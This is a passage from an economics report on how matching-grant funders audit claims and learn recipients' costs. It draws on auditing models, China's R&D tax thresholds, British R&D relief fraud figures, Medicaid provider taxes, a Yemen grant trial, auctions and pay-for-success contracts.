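Large fines create another problem if recipients can bribe auditors. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who rely on an imperfect auditor to check on a manager. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent, so the harshest possible punishment is not the best one. They also find that an auditor is useful only if he has good information and the manager has a lot to lose. At $2 per false dollar,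 A would be fined $24 million for $12 million of false spending, and would gladly pay an auditor a few million to overlook it.

### When honest people disagree about what counts

The calculations so far assume that auditors can tell whether a reported dollar was spent on the purpose the funder is matching. But an access road may serve both the embankment and a new housing estate, and AI research may make a system both safer and easier to sell. Two competent auditors could disagree about how much of either cost qualifies for the match.

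The Pentagon's famous $436 hammer was partly a problem of this kind. According to Bougheas and Worrall, the same hammer cost $7 in a hardware store, but much of the difference was overhead and extra labour that contractors charged under the Pentagon's own accounting rules.

Suppose auditors wrongly reject 10 percent of the genuine spending they check and fine the recipient as if it had lied. With a 25 percent audit rate and a fine of $2 per rejected dollar, the expected fine is 5 cents per genuine dollar reported. A would expect to lose $0.8 million on the $16 million it must report for the large grant, and about $0.11 million on the $2.25 million it must report for the small one. The best menu makes the large grant only slightly better for A than the small one, so this modest risk of unfair fines is enough to make A take the small grant and do no extra work.

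These errors also weaken the deterrent. A false dollar carries an expected fine of 50 cents and a genuine dollar carries one of 5 cents, so lying adds only 45 cents to the expected fine. To restore the difference to 50 cents, the funder would have to audit about 28 percent of reports, which would also increase the burden on honest recipients.

Vague rules may still save the funder money. *Randomness in tax enforcement* (Scotchmer and Slemrod, 1989) studies taxpayers who are unsure how much income an auditor would assess. In most cases, greater uncertainty leads them to report more income, and the government collects more revenue. Grant recipients might similarly leave doubtful items out of their claims. But the most cautious recipients would leave out the most, so a funder trying to learn about costs or stakes would mistake caution for low spending.

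### How much of a padded bill the funder can share

Cost padding limits the share of a recipient's reported spending a funder can safely pay. Laffont and Tirole (1992), in *Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion*, find that a regulator that cannot audit for padding must use fixed-price contracts. A fixed price does not depend on reported spending, so the funder is no longer matching it.

Under the original menu for villages whose embankments cost between $100,000 and $120,000, villages with higher costs chose a larger funder's share, s, and a smaller fixed fee. A village that chooses s pays 1 − s of each padded dollar. If that dollar is worth 60 cents to its council, padding is profitable whenever s is above 0.4, which is the case for every village with a cost type above $108,000, or 60 percent of them. If the council can pocket the whole dollar, padding is profitable at any positive share.

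The funder could then offer every village a fixed price of $110,000. Even the village with the highest costs would accept, because it can cut its bill to $100,000 with effort equivalent to losing $10,000. The average payment would be $110,000, compared with about $106,700 under the menu with honest bills. The village with the lowest costs would keep a rent of $20,000 instead of $10,000. Because every village would accept the same price, the funder would no longer learn anything about their costs.

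Audits make cost sharing possible again. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm bears the largest share of its costs when the regulator cannot audit, a smaller share under imperfect audits, and the smallest under perfect ones. The effect of corrupt auditors is ambiguous. A firm that bears most of its costs has little reason to pad them, so bribery does less harm, but the firm also earns higher rents, which gives it more reason to suppress evidence against it.

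### Choosing which claims to audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks when an uninformed party should pay to check what an informed party reports. In his model, one person has an uncertain income and contracts with someone who can observe it only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the income, because the informed person would always report whatever income led to the smallest payment. The best contract of this form sets a fixed payment and calls for an audit only when the informed person reports a low income. Townsend uses this to explain why a company's bond pays a fixed amount unless the company declares bankruptcy, and why insurance customers bear small losses themselves.

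For a funder, a high cost is the equivalent of a low income. Suppose each village's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $120,000, no village can reduce it, and an audit costs the funder $10,000. Without audits, the funder has to pay every village $120,000. It would spend the same on average if it audited every village and paid the true cost. It spends less if it offers $110,000 without an audit and audits any village that claims more. Half the villages take the fixed sum, and the funder spends an average of $117,500 per village, including audits.

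Townsend also shows that auditing claims at random can be better than auditing them with certainty, which he regards as a serious criticism of his main model. No village in the example can gain more than $10,000 by exaggerating its costs. If a village caught lying ends up $30,000 worse off, checking a quarter of the claims above $110,000 is enough to deter lying. The average cost then falls to $113,750.

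Bougheas and Worrall model both audits and padding, and find that the regulator should again audit firms that report high costs. If an audit verifies only the total bill, the audited high-cost firms still pad, while low-cost firms take a fixed price and do not. If an audit can separate true costs from padding, high-cost firms receive exactly their true costs and have no reason to pad, but the low-cost firms, which aren't audited, do pad. A funder that finds no padding in the accounts it audits may therefore be wrong to assume there is none in the others.

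Audits can also fail because too many people lie at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal that announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. On average, a false claim earns the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. That amount is the same for everyone who makes a given false claim, while honesty pays more to people who qualify for larger sums. People who qualify for less than some cutoff therefore make the most profitable false claim, and those who qualify for more tell the truth.

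In one example from Das and colleagues, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the audit probability is p, someone who qualifies only for the low payment expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from honesty, so lying pays more when p is below 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, both choices pay the same, and Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the principal. The principal's payoff is 0.25 in that case, but nearly 1.88 if it audits slightly more often. Higher penalties would allow proportionally fewer audits.

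A fixed number of audits is more fragile. Suppose 100 applicants face these payments, 50 of them qualify for the high payment, and the principal can afford 20 audits. If everyone is honest, it can check 40 percent of the high claims, and nobody wants to lie. But if all 100 make high claims, it can check only 20 percent, and lying is profitable. Both outcomes are stable, and Das and colleagues show that everyone claiming the high payment remains possible in this example unless the principal can afford more than 25 audits, however it distributes them. A funder could receive honest claims for years and then see false ones spread quickly once applicants expected others to make them.

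Their model assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so it does not cover recipients that have spent the grant and own nothing else. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a principal that divides a good among several agents but can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much of the good as possible. The principal's best scheme combines targeted random audits with allocations that differ from the ones it would choose if it knew the truth. A funder with too few auditors can therefore end up giving even honest recipients grants of the wrong size.

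The funder must also carry out the audits it has announced. If the threat of an audit works, every report is honest, and auditing the reports afterward wastes money. But if the funder skips the audits to save that money, recipients will soon have almost nothing to lose by overstating their spending.

### When the best contract allows some falsification

A funder may do better with terms under which some recipients lie. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study a risk-averse person who can misrepresent his income at a cost. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that gives him no reason to lie ignores differences among low incomes and responds less than one for one to differences among higher ones. But they find that a contract with some falsification can be better still.

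Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems*, explain that falsification wastes resources but can reduce the information rents the uninformed party has to pay. Bougheas and Worrall illustrate this with an example in which a firm's true cost is either zero or $2 million, with equal odds, and the regulator sees only the reported cost. Exaggerating by x million dollars costs the firm x²/8 million dollars, so large exaggerations are much more expensive than small ones.

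Suppose first that the regulator wants every firm to report its cost accurately. It pays $2 million to a firm that reports a cost of $2 million. A low-cost firm could claim the same payment by exaggerating its cost by $2 million. The exaggeration would cost it $0.5 million, leaving it with $1.5 million. The regulator therefore has to pay the low-cost firm $1.5 million to report honestly, so the average payment is $1.75 million.

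Now suppose the regulator pays only firms that report either zero or $3 million. A high-cost firm has to exaggerate by $1 million, which costs it $0.125 million, so the regulator pays it $2.125 million. To get the same payment, a low-cost firm would have to exaggerate by $3 million, which would cost it $1.125 million and leave it with $1 million. The regulator can therefore pay it $1 million to report honestly, and the average payment falls to about $1.56 million. The high-cost firm's small exaggeration makes its report harder to imitate, much as extra spending on water treatment did for the high-cost town.

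The method works only if large lies cost more per dollar than small ones. If every false dollar cost the same φ, as in the example with A and B, requiring another $1 million of false spending would cost both firms the same amount. The regulator would have to compensate the high-cost firm for that cost, and the low-cost firm could collect the same compensation, so the rent would not change.

The example also shows why the revelation principle needs care when lying is costly. In Townsend's model an announcement costs nothing, so he can consider only honest contracts without missing a better one. With costly falsification, a researcher who considered only contracts that produce accurate accounts would stop at $1.75 million. Bougheas and Worrall instead separate what the firm tells the regulator from what it puts in its books. The firm reports its type honestly in a costless message, and the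 contract specifies the total cost that its accounts must show. The revelation principle applies to the message, but the contract must also give the firm a reason to pad its accounts.

A funder could hardly publish a rule telling recipients to inflate their bills, though a generous overhead allowance might have a similar effect. Bougheas and Worrall conclude that evidence of padding alone does not prove that a firm has broken its contract, because the contract may have allowed for it. But a funder that relies on this argument needs to know how much padding to expect from each type of recipient, and a recipient that padded more than expected would have the same excuse.

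## Misreporting and additional spending in existing schemes

The examples so far have used an assumed cost for each false dollar. Governments have run large schemes in which recipients could relabel expenses, exaggerate claims or get their own contributions back, and researchers and auditors have estimated how often they did. Other researchers have studied whether the subsidised spending would have happened anyway. This work shows how far a funder can trust the spending figures it would use to infer recipients' true costs, but none of it directly tests whether a match led recipients to reveal those costs.

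### A tax cut for research in China

Under rules that China introduced in 2008, companies that qualified as high-tech enterprises paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. To qualify, a company had to report research and development spending above a threshold, which was 3 percent of sales for companies with annual sales above 200 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales between 50 and 200 million, and 6 percent for smaller ones. Companies also had to meet conditions on their products and workforce, apply for the status, and pass a special audit.

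Like the large grant in the menu for A and B, this scheme pays nothing until spending reaches a threshold. The reward can be much larger than the last bit of spending needed to reach it. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million. If it raises its reported research spending from 2.9 to 3 percent of sales, an increase of 1 million yuan, its tax bill falls by 10 million.

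Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturers a year, of which about 8 percent reported any research. Many firms reported just enough research to qualify for the tax cut, whereas without it the number of firms should change smoothly from one level of research to the next. Large firms bunched at their threshold of 3 percent, medium ones at 4 percent and small ones at 6 percent, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Before 2008, every firm faced a threshold of 5 percent, and firms bunched only there. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low tax rates, did not bunch until the reform took those rates away. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the tax cut.

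To estimate how much the programme raised reported research, Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold. The curve shows roughly how many firms would have reported each level of research without the programme. By this estimate, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent among large firms in the affected range, 17 percent among medium firms and 10 percent among small ones.

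But about half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did about 80 percent of the small ones. Some may have had too few graduates on staff or too few high-tech products to qualify, so a funder couldn't conclude that a firm outside the programme found research expensive.

### Separating relabelled research from real research

Chinese accounting rules treat research as one part of administrative expenses, which also include office salaries, business travel and equipment. A firm can therefore overstate its research spending by relabelling other administrative expenses as research. Inventing an expense is riskier, because the tax authority also holds invoices from the firm's suppliers. The proposed tax credits for AI developers' safety spending would be open to the same relabelling.

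Firms' other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold, though they would have had no obvious reason to fall if firms had simply done more research. The drop was 1.4 percent of sales for small firms, 1.3 percent for medium firms and 0.8 percent for large firms. For large firms, this was about a quarter of the research they had to report. Chen and colleagues found no similar drop at the thresholds for other size groups, and no sign that firms were manipulating their sales or other costs.

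The drop does not directly measure relabelling, because firms that choose to join the programme may differ from the rest in other ways. Some firms may also have cut office costs to pay for research, or found research expenses they had previously filed under administration.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which firms differ in productivity, in how hard it is to expand their research, and in what certification costs them. Each firm can reach the threshold through real research, relabelling or both, and the cost of relabelling rises steeply as the relabelled share grows. They fitted the model to large firms, which did more than 80 percent of the research, so that it reproduced the bunching, the drop in administrative expenses and the differences in productivity. In the fitted model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported research on average among firms that respond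 to the programme.

This figure is close to the quarter suggested by the raw drop, but that doesn't independently confirm it, because the model estimates the cost of relabelling mainly from the same drop. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop came from real changes in spending, the estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly and their other estimates barely changed.

In the model, a firm at the tenth percentile relabels 4.3 percent of its reported research, and one at the ninetieth relabels 42.3 percent. If both are large firms that report spending exactly 3 percent of sales on research, they actually spend about 2.9 percent and 1.7 percent. The firms that relabel the most tend to be those that find it hardest to expand their research, so a funder that took a report of 3 percent as a sign of low research costs would be most mistaken about them.

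The programme also led to more real research. The median firm that responded increased its real research by 16.4 percent, according to the model.

### When a threshold does better than a tax credit

Chen and colleagues used the model to compare the programme with a simplified version of the American research tax credit, which refunds 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. They measured how much tax revenue each scheme costs relative to the additional real research it produces. Without relabelling, this ratio is 0.15 for the credit and 2.5 for the Chinese programme, which costs more because a firm that qualifies pays less tax on all of its profits.

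If firms relabel 24 percent of what they report under the credit, its score worsens to 4.13. An example with numbers chosen to fit the simulation shows why. Suppose the credit leads a firm to raise its real research from 100 million yuan to 101.2 million, and the firm relabels other spending so that it reports 133.2 million. After corporate tax, the credit costs the government about 15 percent of the reported increase, or 5 million yuan. The government gets 1.2 million yuan of additional research, so each additional yuan of research costs it more than 4 yuan. The two schemes cost the same when firms relabel about 14 percent under the credit.

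Unlike a credit, a threshold limits false claims, because a firm that has reached 3 percent gains nothing by reporting more. This limit does not fully explain the result, however. When Chen and colleagues assumed that relabelling was as costly for firms under the credit as under the threshold, firms did not relabel at all under the credit, because each false yuan earned only the credit rate. Under the threshold, a few false yuan can secure the entire tax cut. For the same reason, at a φ of 0.35, A reported truthfully under the simple match but misreported under the menu.

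Chen and colleagues attribute the threshold's advantage to the tax authority having fewer firms to watch. Every firm that does research can claim a credit, so the authority can't examine each one as closely and relabelling becomes easier. Under the Chinese programme, the authority concentrates its audits on the firms that apply. The limit on false claims matters most when relabelling is easy enough to be profitable under either scheme.

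The comparison is less certain than the evidence of bunching because Chen and colleagues did not observe firms under such a credit. They assumed a cost of relabelling at which firms would again relabel 24 percent, then calculated the results. A tax authority with enough staff to make relabelling expensive for every firm would do better with the credit.

A threshold also works less well as the reward grows. In simulations with a threshold of 6 percent, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. The larger reward attracts less productive firms and firms that find it harder to expand their research. Chen and colleagues find that a threshold of 6 percent with a tax rate of 17 percent would have produced about as much additional research from large firms as the actual policy, at a lower cost.

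### Error and fraud in British research claims

Britain's research tax reliefs are more like a match than a threshold, because a company that claims more spending gets more relief. Britain had one scheme for small and medium-sized companies and a less generous one used mainly by large companies, until the government merged them for accounting periods starting from April 2024. Small companies that do a lot of research get extra support under the new arrangements.

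The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has long checked suspicious claims, but these checks cannot show how common errors are among all claims. For the 2020-21 tax year, HMRC began random enquiries, in which officers inspect a representative sample of small companies' claims in detail. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that error and fraud came to 17.6 percent of the cost of the reliefs in 2021-22, or £1.3 billion.

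The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, gives a figure of 9.9 percent, or £759 million, for 2022-23. The accountancy firm BDO breaks this down by scheme in *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims actually a success?* The latest figures, in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (July 2026), include a measured rate for 2023-24 and projections for the following two years.

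| Year | Type of figure | All claims | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | Measured | 17.6% | 25.8% | 4.6% |
| 2022-23 | Measured | 9.9% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| 2023-24 | Measured | 6.4% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| 2024-25 | Projected | 5.3% | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| 2025-26 | Projected | 5.3% | 11.0% | 1.3% |

The measured rates are for the two old schemes, while the projections separate companies by size. Some small companies used the scheme in the right-hand column. HMRC also changed its method for large companies in the 2026 report. It had relied on assumptions and administrative data, but for 2023-24 experienced officers reviewed random samples of claims. The right-hand column is therefore a poor guide to whether large companies' claims have become more accurate.

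Some of the improvement may be due to chance. HMRC's range for the overall rate in 2023-24 runs from 3.8 to 11.1 percent, which includes the previous year's 9.9 percent, and the fall in the small-company scheme from 2022-23 is not statistically significant. The overall rate also fell because the small-company scheme shrank from about 58 percent of the total cost to about 41 percent. If the shares had stayed the same, the rate for 2023-24 would have been about 7.8 percent.

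HMRC's earlier projections were too high. In 2024 it projected 13.3 percent for 2022-23 and 7.8 percent for 2023-24, but later measured 9.9 and 6.4 percent. The current projection of 5.3 percent could also change a good deal once officers inspect actual claims.

HMRC introduced several measures during these years. From August 2023, companies had to claim digitally, provide additional information, and name a responsible officer and any adviser who had helped. About half of claimants had previously sent no extra information. These requirements are a small burden for a company that has done research, but they probably made false claims harder because a company that hasn't done any would have to invent the details.

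The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021-22 to 65,690 for 2022-23. The value of claims fell most for claims on spending below £20,000 and in sectors such as hospitality and the arts, where HMRC would expect little research. The number of compliance staff had also grown from about 100 in 2020-21 to more than 500. Random enquiries show the level of error and fraud, but not how much each measure contributed to the fall.

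Advisers contributed to misreporting among small companies. In an illustrative example from HMRC, an adviser tells a restaurant that developing recipes counts as research, and the restaurant receives £4,000 in relief. The adviser takes £1,600, and a year later the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. More than 90 percent of claims that were fraudulent or showed signs of fraud used bank accounts in someone else's name. From April 2024, HMRC mostly stopped paying relief into advisers' accounts.

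HMRC reviews every claim by a large business and encourages these companies to raise doubtful points before they file. That may help explain why their projected error rate is 1.3 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for small companies. Small companies account for about £409 million of the £475 million in error and fraud that HMRC projects for 2025-26.

The share of money claimed wrongly understates the problem for a funder that wants to learn from individual claims. In 2021-22, error and fraud made up about a quarter of the cost of the small-company scheme, but about half of the claims were at least partly wrong and 30 percent were entirely wrong. HMRC's figures include honest mistakes, so they are not directly comparable with the Chinese estimate of relabelling. They also don't show how much of the genuine research was additional.

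### Contributions that return to the contributor

The British figures concern what recipients claim to have bought. In Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme, the problem is often whether the state has really paid its share.

States can tax hospitals and other health care providers and use the revenue to finance their share of Medicaid. Suppose a state with a federal share of 50 percent collects $100 million from its hospitals, then raises its Medicaid payments to them by $200 million. The federal government pays half of the increase, and the tax covers the other half, so the hospitals gain $100 million at no net cost to the state. If the state raises the payments by only $150 million, the federal government pays $75 million, which funds a $50 million gain for the hospitals and leaves the state $25 million for other purposes.

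A state can do much the same with hospitals owned by counties or other public bodies. The hospital or its owner transfers money to the state, which counts it as part of its own share and sends it back with federal money added. An auditor who checks these payments will find that each one took place. But like the village whose contractor donated money back, the state has contributed less than it appears to, and its φ is close to zero.

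Baicker and Staiger (2005), in *Fiscal Shenanigans, Targeted Federal Health Care Funds, and Patient Mortality*, examined whether this practice affected patients. They studied extra Medicaid payments to hospitals that treat many poor people and identified the states best able to divert the money. In those states, payments to public hospitals had no significant effect on patient mortality. Payments that states did not divert were associated with significant declines in mortality.

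This method does not depend on the accounts. If money reaches a hospital only on paper, its patients should be no better off. But states that can easily divert money may differ from others in ways that also affect mortality, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The comparison also shows only whether the money did any good, not what the hospitals' care cost.

Congress has restricted provider taxes since 1991. The taxes must generally be broad and uniform, and a state may not guarantee that providers will get their money back. But a tax of no more than 6 percent of providers' net patient revenue automatically passes the test for indirect guarantees, so states could still return much of the money through higher payments.

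The budget law of July 2025, Public Law 119-21, generally stops states from introducing new provider taxes or increasing existing ones. For states that expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, it also lowers the 6 percent limit by half a percentage point a year from fiscal year 2028, to 3.5 percent in 2032. Nursing homes and certain care facilities for people with disabilities are exempt from this reduction. The law also restricts the extra payments that states can direct Medicaid insurers to make to providers.

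These limits reduce how much money can circulate this way, but they don't separate real contributions from circular ones. One state may use a 3 percent tax to move money from hospitals with few Medicaid patients to hospitals with many, which is a real sacrifice for the first group. Another state may return nearly all of a 3 percent tax to the hospitals that paid it. To tell the two apart, the federal government would have to compare what each hospital pays with what it gets back.

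### A randomised trial in Yemen

Even if every contribution is real, a funder still has to find out what recipients would have spent without the grant. The most reliable way is to offer the grant to some applicants at random and compare them with the rest, since the two groups should otherwise be similar on average.

Such trials are hard to complete. *Learning from the Experiments That Never Happened* (Campos, Coville and colleagues, 2014) describes how attempts to test seven matching grant programmes for firms in six African countries all failed. The immediate reasons were repeated delays, politicians who would not allow random selection, and too few participants. Strict eligibility rules contributed to the shortage, and project staff had little incentive to make the trials work. A programme with too few applicants can't leave any out for comparison, so the programmes that researchers do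 manage to test may be unusually popular or well run.

The eighth attempt, in Yemen after the Arab Spring, succeeded. The grant paid half the cost of business services such as accounting systems, websites, training and marketing, and of some equipment, up to $10,000. According to a World Bank blog post on the trial, the organisers applied lessons from the earlier failures by keeping the eligibility rules broad and the application form simple, and by advertising the programme well. Applicants needed an office in Sana'a or Aden and at least six months in operation (McKenzie's data files for the study).

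*The Additionality Impact of a Matching Grant Program for Small Firms* (Assaf, Cusolito and McKenzie, 2015) reports that, in the first year, firms offered the grant introduced more new products, did more marketing, made more capital investments and were more likely to upgrade their accounting systems and to report sales growth. The grant therefore led to activity that the firms would not have undertaken without it. War then interrupted the study, so there is little evidence on whether the benefits lasted. The sales result is also less certain than the others because it relies on the firms' own reports, and grant recipients may want to make the grant look effective.

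To see how such a trial measures additionality, suppose a funder offers 100 firms half the cost of a website and 60 use the offer. Among 100 similar firms without the offer, 35 build a website with their own money. The grant then caused about 25 of the 60 websites, and the funder paid towards another 35 that firms would have built anyway. The funder can count websites instead of relying on receipts, so inflated bills would not distort this result.

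By the earlier condition for additionality, the 25 firms are those for which a website is worth at least half its cost but less than the full cost. The trial shows roughly how many firms are in this range, but not which ones they are or what their websites would cost. Randomly varying the match rate would show how many firms value a website at, for example, a quarter or three quarters of its cost. But as with A and C, no match rate could distinguish a firm that values an $8,000 website at $6,000 from one that values a $4,000 website at $3,000.

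## Other ways to obtain the information: competition, payment for results and direct reports

A matching funder relies on a spending figure that recipients can falsify. Even an accurate figure doesn't separate a recipient's costs from its stakes. The funder could instead make recipients compete for its money, pay for results, reward people for honestly reporting what they know, or let several contributors jointly decide where its money goes. The table compares these schemes with a matching grant.

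| Scheme | What the funder must observe | What it can learn | How participants can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching grant | Spending on the work | A mixture of cost and stake | Relabelling, cost padding |
| Auction | Bids, and whether the winner does the work | The smallest grant each bidder would accept | Collusion, poor work |
| Payment for results | Whether a recipient succeeded | Whether its chances justify its costs | Meeting the target but not its purpose |
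| Rewarded survey | Answers and predictions | What respondents believe | Agreeing on answers |
| Quadratic funding | Contributions and who made them | How much each contributor values more funding | Collusion, false identities |

### Bidding for the smallest grant

Suppose a funder can support only one embankment, and three villages want the money. The smallest grant a village would accept is its cost θ minus its stake b.

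| Village | Cost (θ) | Stake (b) | Smallest acceptable grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| East | $120,000 | $65,000 | $55,000 |
| West | $90,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |

In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If all three villages bid truthfully, North wins and receives $55,000, which is $15,000 more than it needs.

North gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. If it bid $50,000, it would still receive $55,000, and if it bid more than $55,000, it would lose the auction. East could win by bidding less than $40,000, but it would then receive $40,000, which is $15,000 less than its cost. Another village's bid sets the winner's payment, so a village's own bid affects only whether it wins. Each village therefore does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others bid.

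If the winner instead received the amount it bid, a truthful bid would earn nothing, so North would bid just below what it expected East to bid. The funder would then have to know North's expectations to work out how much North needed.

Even truthful bids reveal only the difference between cost and stake. A village with a cost of $200,000 and a stake of $160,000 would bid the same as North. This doesn't matter to a funder that pays a fixed sum for a finished embankment, but it does if villages bid the smallest share of their costs they would accept from the funder. A village with a cost of $300,000 and a stake of $200,000 needs a share of only one third, so it would beat North, which needs 40 percent. It would then receive the share North needs, 40 percent of its own costs or $120,000, and have a reason to pad those costs.

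### Collusion, few bidders and differing quality

This auction makes honesty easiest for individual bidders, but it also makes collusion easier to sustain than if winners received their own bids. If East agrees to bid $80,000, North receives West's bid of $70,000 instead of $55,000, and the two can split the extra $15,000. East gives up nothing, because it would have lost anyway, and it has no reason to break the agreement, because it would have to bid less than $40,000 to win. If winners received their own bids, North would have to bid nearly $70,000 to profit from the agreement, and East could then break it by bidding $65,000.

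The funder also needs enough bidders. If each village's smallest acceptable grant is equally likely to be anywhere between $40,000 and $100,000, the winner receives $60,000 on average when there are five bidders, $70,000 when there are three and $80,000 when there are two. A single bidder receives the maximum the funder has set.

Now suppose that North's embankment would save people downstream $50,000, East's $100,000 and West's $75,000. If the funder values these savings, it should rank the villages by savings minus bid. East then comes first with $45,000, North second with $10,000 and West last with $5,000. To keep bids truthful, the funder has to pay East $90,000, the bid at which East would have tied with North.

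This requires the funder to know the quality of each embankment in advance. If it doesn't, East could win by leaving out $20,000 of work that protects only its neighbours and bidding $35,000, so competition on price would favour the village most willing to do poor work.

Science funders usually rank proposals instead of prices. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) explains that this can work because a convincing proposal takes less effort when the idea is good. The proposal is then a signal, like the degree in Spence's model. But in the contest model scientists may also want the grant for private rewards that don't benefit the funder, so a strong proposal may partly show how badly its author wants to win. The effort that losing applicants put into their proposals also produces no research.

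### Firms that would go ahead anyway

An auction can favor projects that would go ahead without a grant. Suppose a fourth village has a cost of $100,000 and a stake of $120,000. It will build its embankment with or without a grant, so its truthful bid is zero. It wins and receives $40,000, the amount North bid. If the funder refused bids of zero, the village would bid slightly more and still win.

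In *The Subsidy Sorting Hat* (Center for Global Development, 2020), Paddy Carter and Mark Plant discuss development finance institutions, which invest public money in private firms in poorer countries and want to subsidise only the firms that need it. They expect auctions to work best in mature sectors with low transaction costs, such as solar parks, where the funder knows what it wants and several firms could build it. They are less sure how an auction would work for a project with a single promoter, which would have little reason to join a process designed to give it the worst terms it will accept.

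A funder can instead offer a contract that firms with other options will turn down. In a model by Christa Hainz and Hendrik Hakenes, a public development bank can tell good projects from mediocre ones, but its staff are tempted to fund the good ones and call them mediocre. The government can prevent this by making the bank charge more interest than private banks, which drives away owners of good projects, as the expensive loan did in the model by Lach and colleagues.

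That loan required almost no contribution from the owner. Carter and Plant suspect that the figure is so low because the model assumes nobody will risk even a tiny sum on a hopeless project. They also point out that real projects succeed to different degrees. A lender that charged more to firms with higher profits would give them a reason to hide those profits. They therefore suggest that the public investor take shares, with an unusually large part of the gains if the firm does well. Firms that could raise private money would still prefer to do so, and the others would keep some reason to succeed.

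### Eliciting costs with a fixed budget

Xu, Zhou and Zhu, in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Government Funding Allocation in Pharmaceutical R&D*, design a competition that should produce accurate cost reports as well as good value. Several small drug companies report their costs to a funder that cannot exceed its budget. The rules set how much each firm receives and the share of its project it gives the funder in return, perhaps as a royalty or a licence. A firm pays to develop the share it gives up, so giving up a large share is cheaper for a firm with low costs.

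The version that Xu and colleagues tested has three firms, each with a cost equally likely to be anywhere between $100 million and $200 million, and each project is worth $220 million to the funder. With a budget of $500 million, the funder takes the whole project from every firm that reports a cost below $160 million and pays each of them $160 million on average. It turns away more expensive firms, even though their projects are worth more than they cost, because raising the cutoff would mean paying every accepted firm more. At this cutoff, 60 percent of firms qualify and the funder gains $60 million from each, which averages $36 million across all firms. The average falls to $35 million if the cutoff is $150 million or $170 million.

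Under these rules, a firm with a cost of $120 million expects to gain $40 million whether it reports $120 million or $150 million, so it has no reason either to lie or to report its exact cost. The funder can be confident only about whether each firm's cost is above or below the cutoff.

With a budget of only $60 million, a firm's exact reported cost matters. The firm that reports the lowest cost receives the whole budget, if that cost is below about $148 million. But every firm that reports a cost below this cutoff must give up part of its project, even if it receives nothing. The table shows the choices for a firm whose true cost is $120 million.

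| Reported cost ($ million) | Share given up | Chance of receiving $60 million | Expected gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 100% | 3.1 |
| 120 | 28% | 64% | 5.2 |
| 140 | 15% | 36% | 4.0 |

A firm does best on average by being honest, but an honest firm that isn't the cheapest loses about $33 million. A small biotech company might well refuse to enter such a competition.

Xu and colleagues tested the rules on 396 people recruited online, who played the firms. The costs they reported did not differ significantly from their true costs, and the errors were smaller than under two simpler schemes. One of these schemes funded the lowest bidders and paid them what they had bid. Participants bid more cautiously under this scheme than theory predicts, partly because they disliked risk and ambiguity. Their caution gave the funder about as much value as the new mechanism did, but the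 cost reports were distorted. Firms with real money at stake might behave differently, because participants saw an explanation of the theoretical solution and earned a bonus only for beating both competitors.

### Paying for success

A funder that pays for results doesn't need to see anyone's accounts, so relabelling gains nothing. In a preliminary draft, Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, compare upfront grants ("push" funding) with payments made only on success ("pull" funding). Each firm privately knows its cost, θ, and its chance of success, p. If the funder offers an upfront grant of g and a success payment of v, a firm takes part when

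g + pv ≥ θ.

The funder wants a given chance that at least one firm succeeds, at the lowest expected cost.

Suppose there are ten firms, with costs equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million and chances of success anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the funder offers each firm $400,000 upfront, four take part on average and two succeed, at a total cost of $1.6 million. If the funder instead offers each firm $600,000 only if it succeeds, three take part on average and two succeed, at a total cost of $1.2 million. The chance of at least one success is 89 percent in both cases. The success payment is cheaper because firms with poor chances don't take part.

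Sayed and Snyder find that, except in boundary cases, the cheapest contract always includes some payment on success. To see why, suppose the funder starts with only an upfront grant and replaces one dollar of it with two dollars paid only on success. A firm with a 50 percent chance of success expects the same payment as before, but the offer becomes more attractive to firms with better chances and less attractive to the rest. The funder therefore gets more successes for about the same money.

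Upfront money can still be useful, because a large success payment gives firms with both low costs and good chances much more than they need to take part. If there are only two firms and the funder wants a 73 percent chance of success, it needs nearly every type of firm to take part. Success payments alone would cost about $2.8 million on average, and upfront grants alone about $1.8 million. The best combination, $750,000 upfront and about $360,000 on success, costs $1.7 million.

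The funder must also set money aside for the payments. With ten firms and separate prizes of $600,000, it would need $6 million in case they all succeeded. Sayed and Snyder show that one pot shared equally among the successful firms requires the least money. In this example, a pot of $1.34 million gives firms the same average reward.

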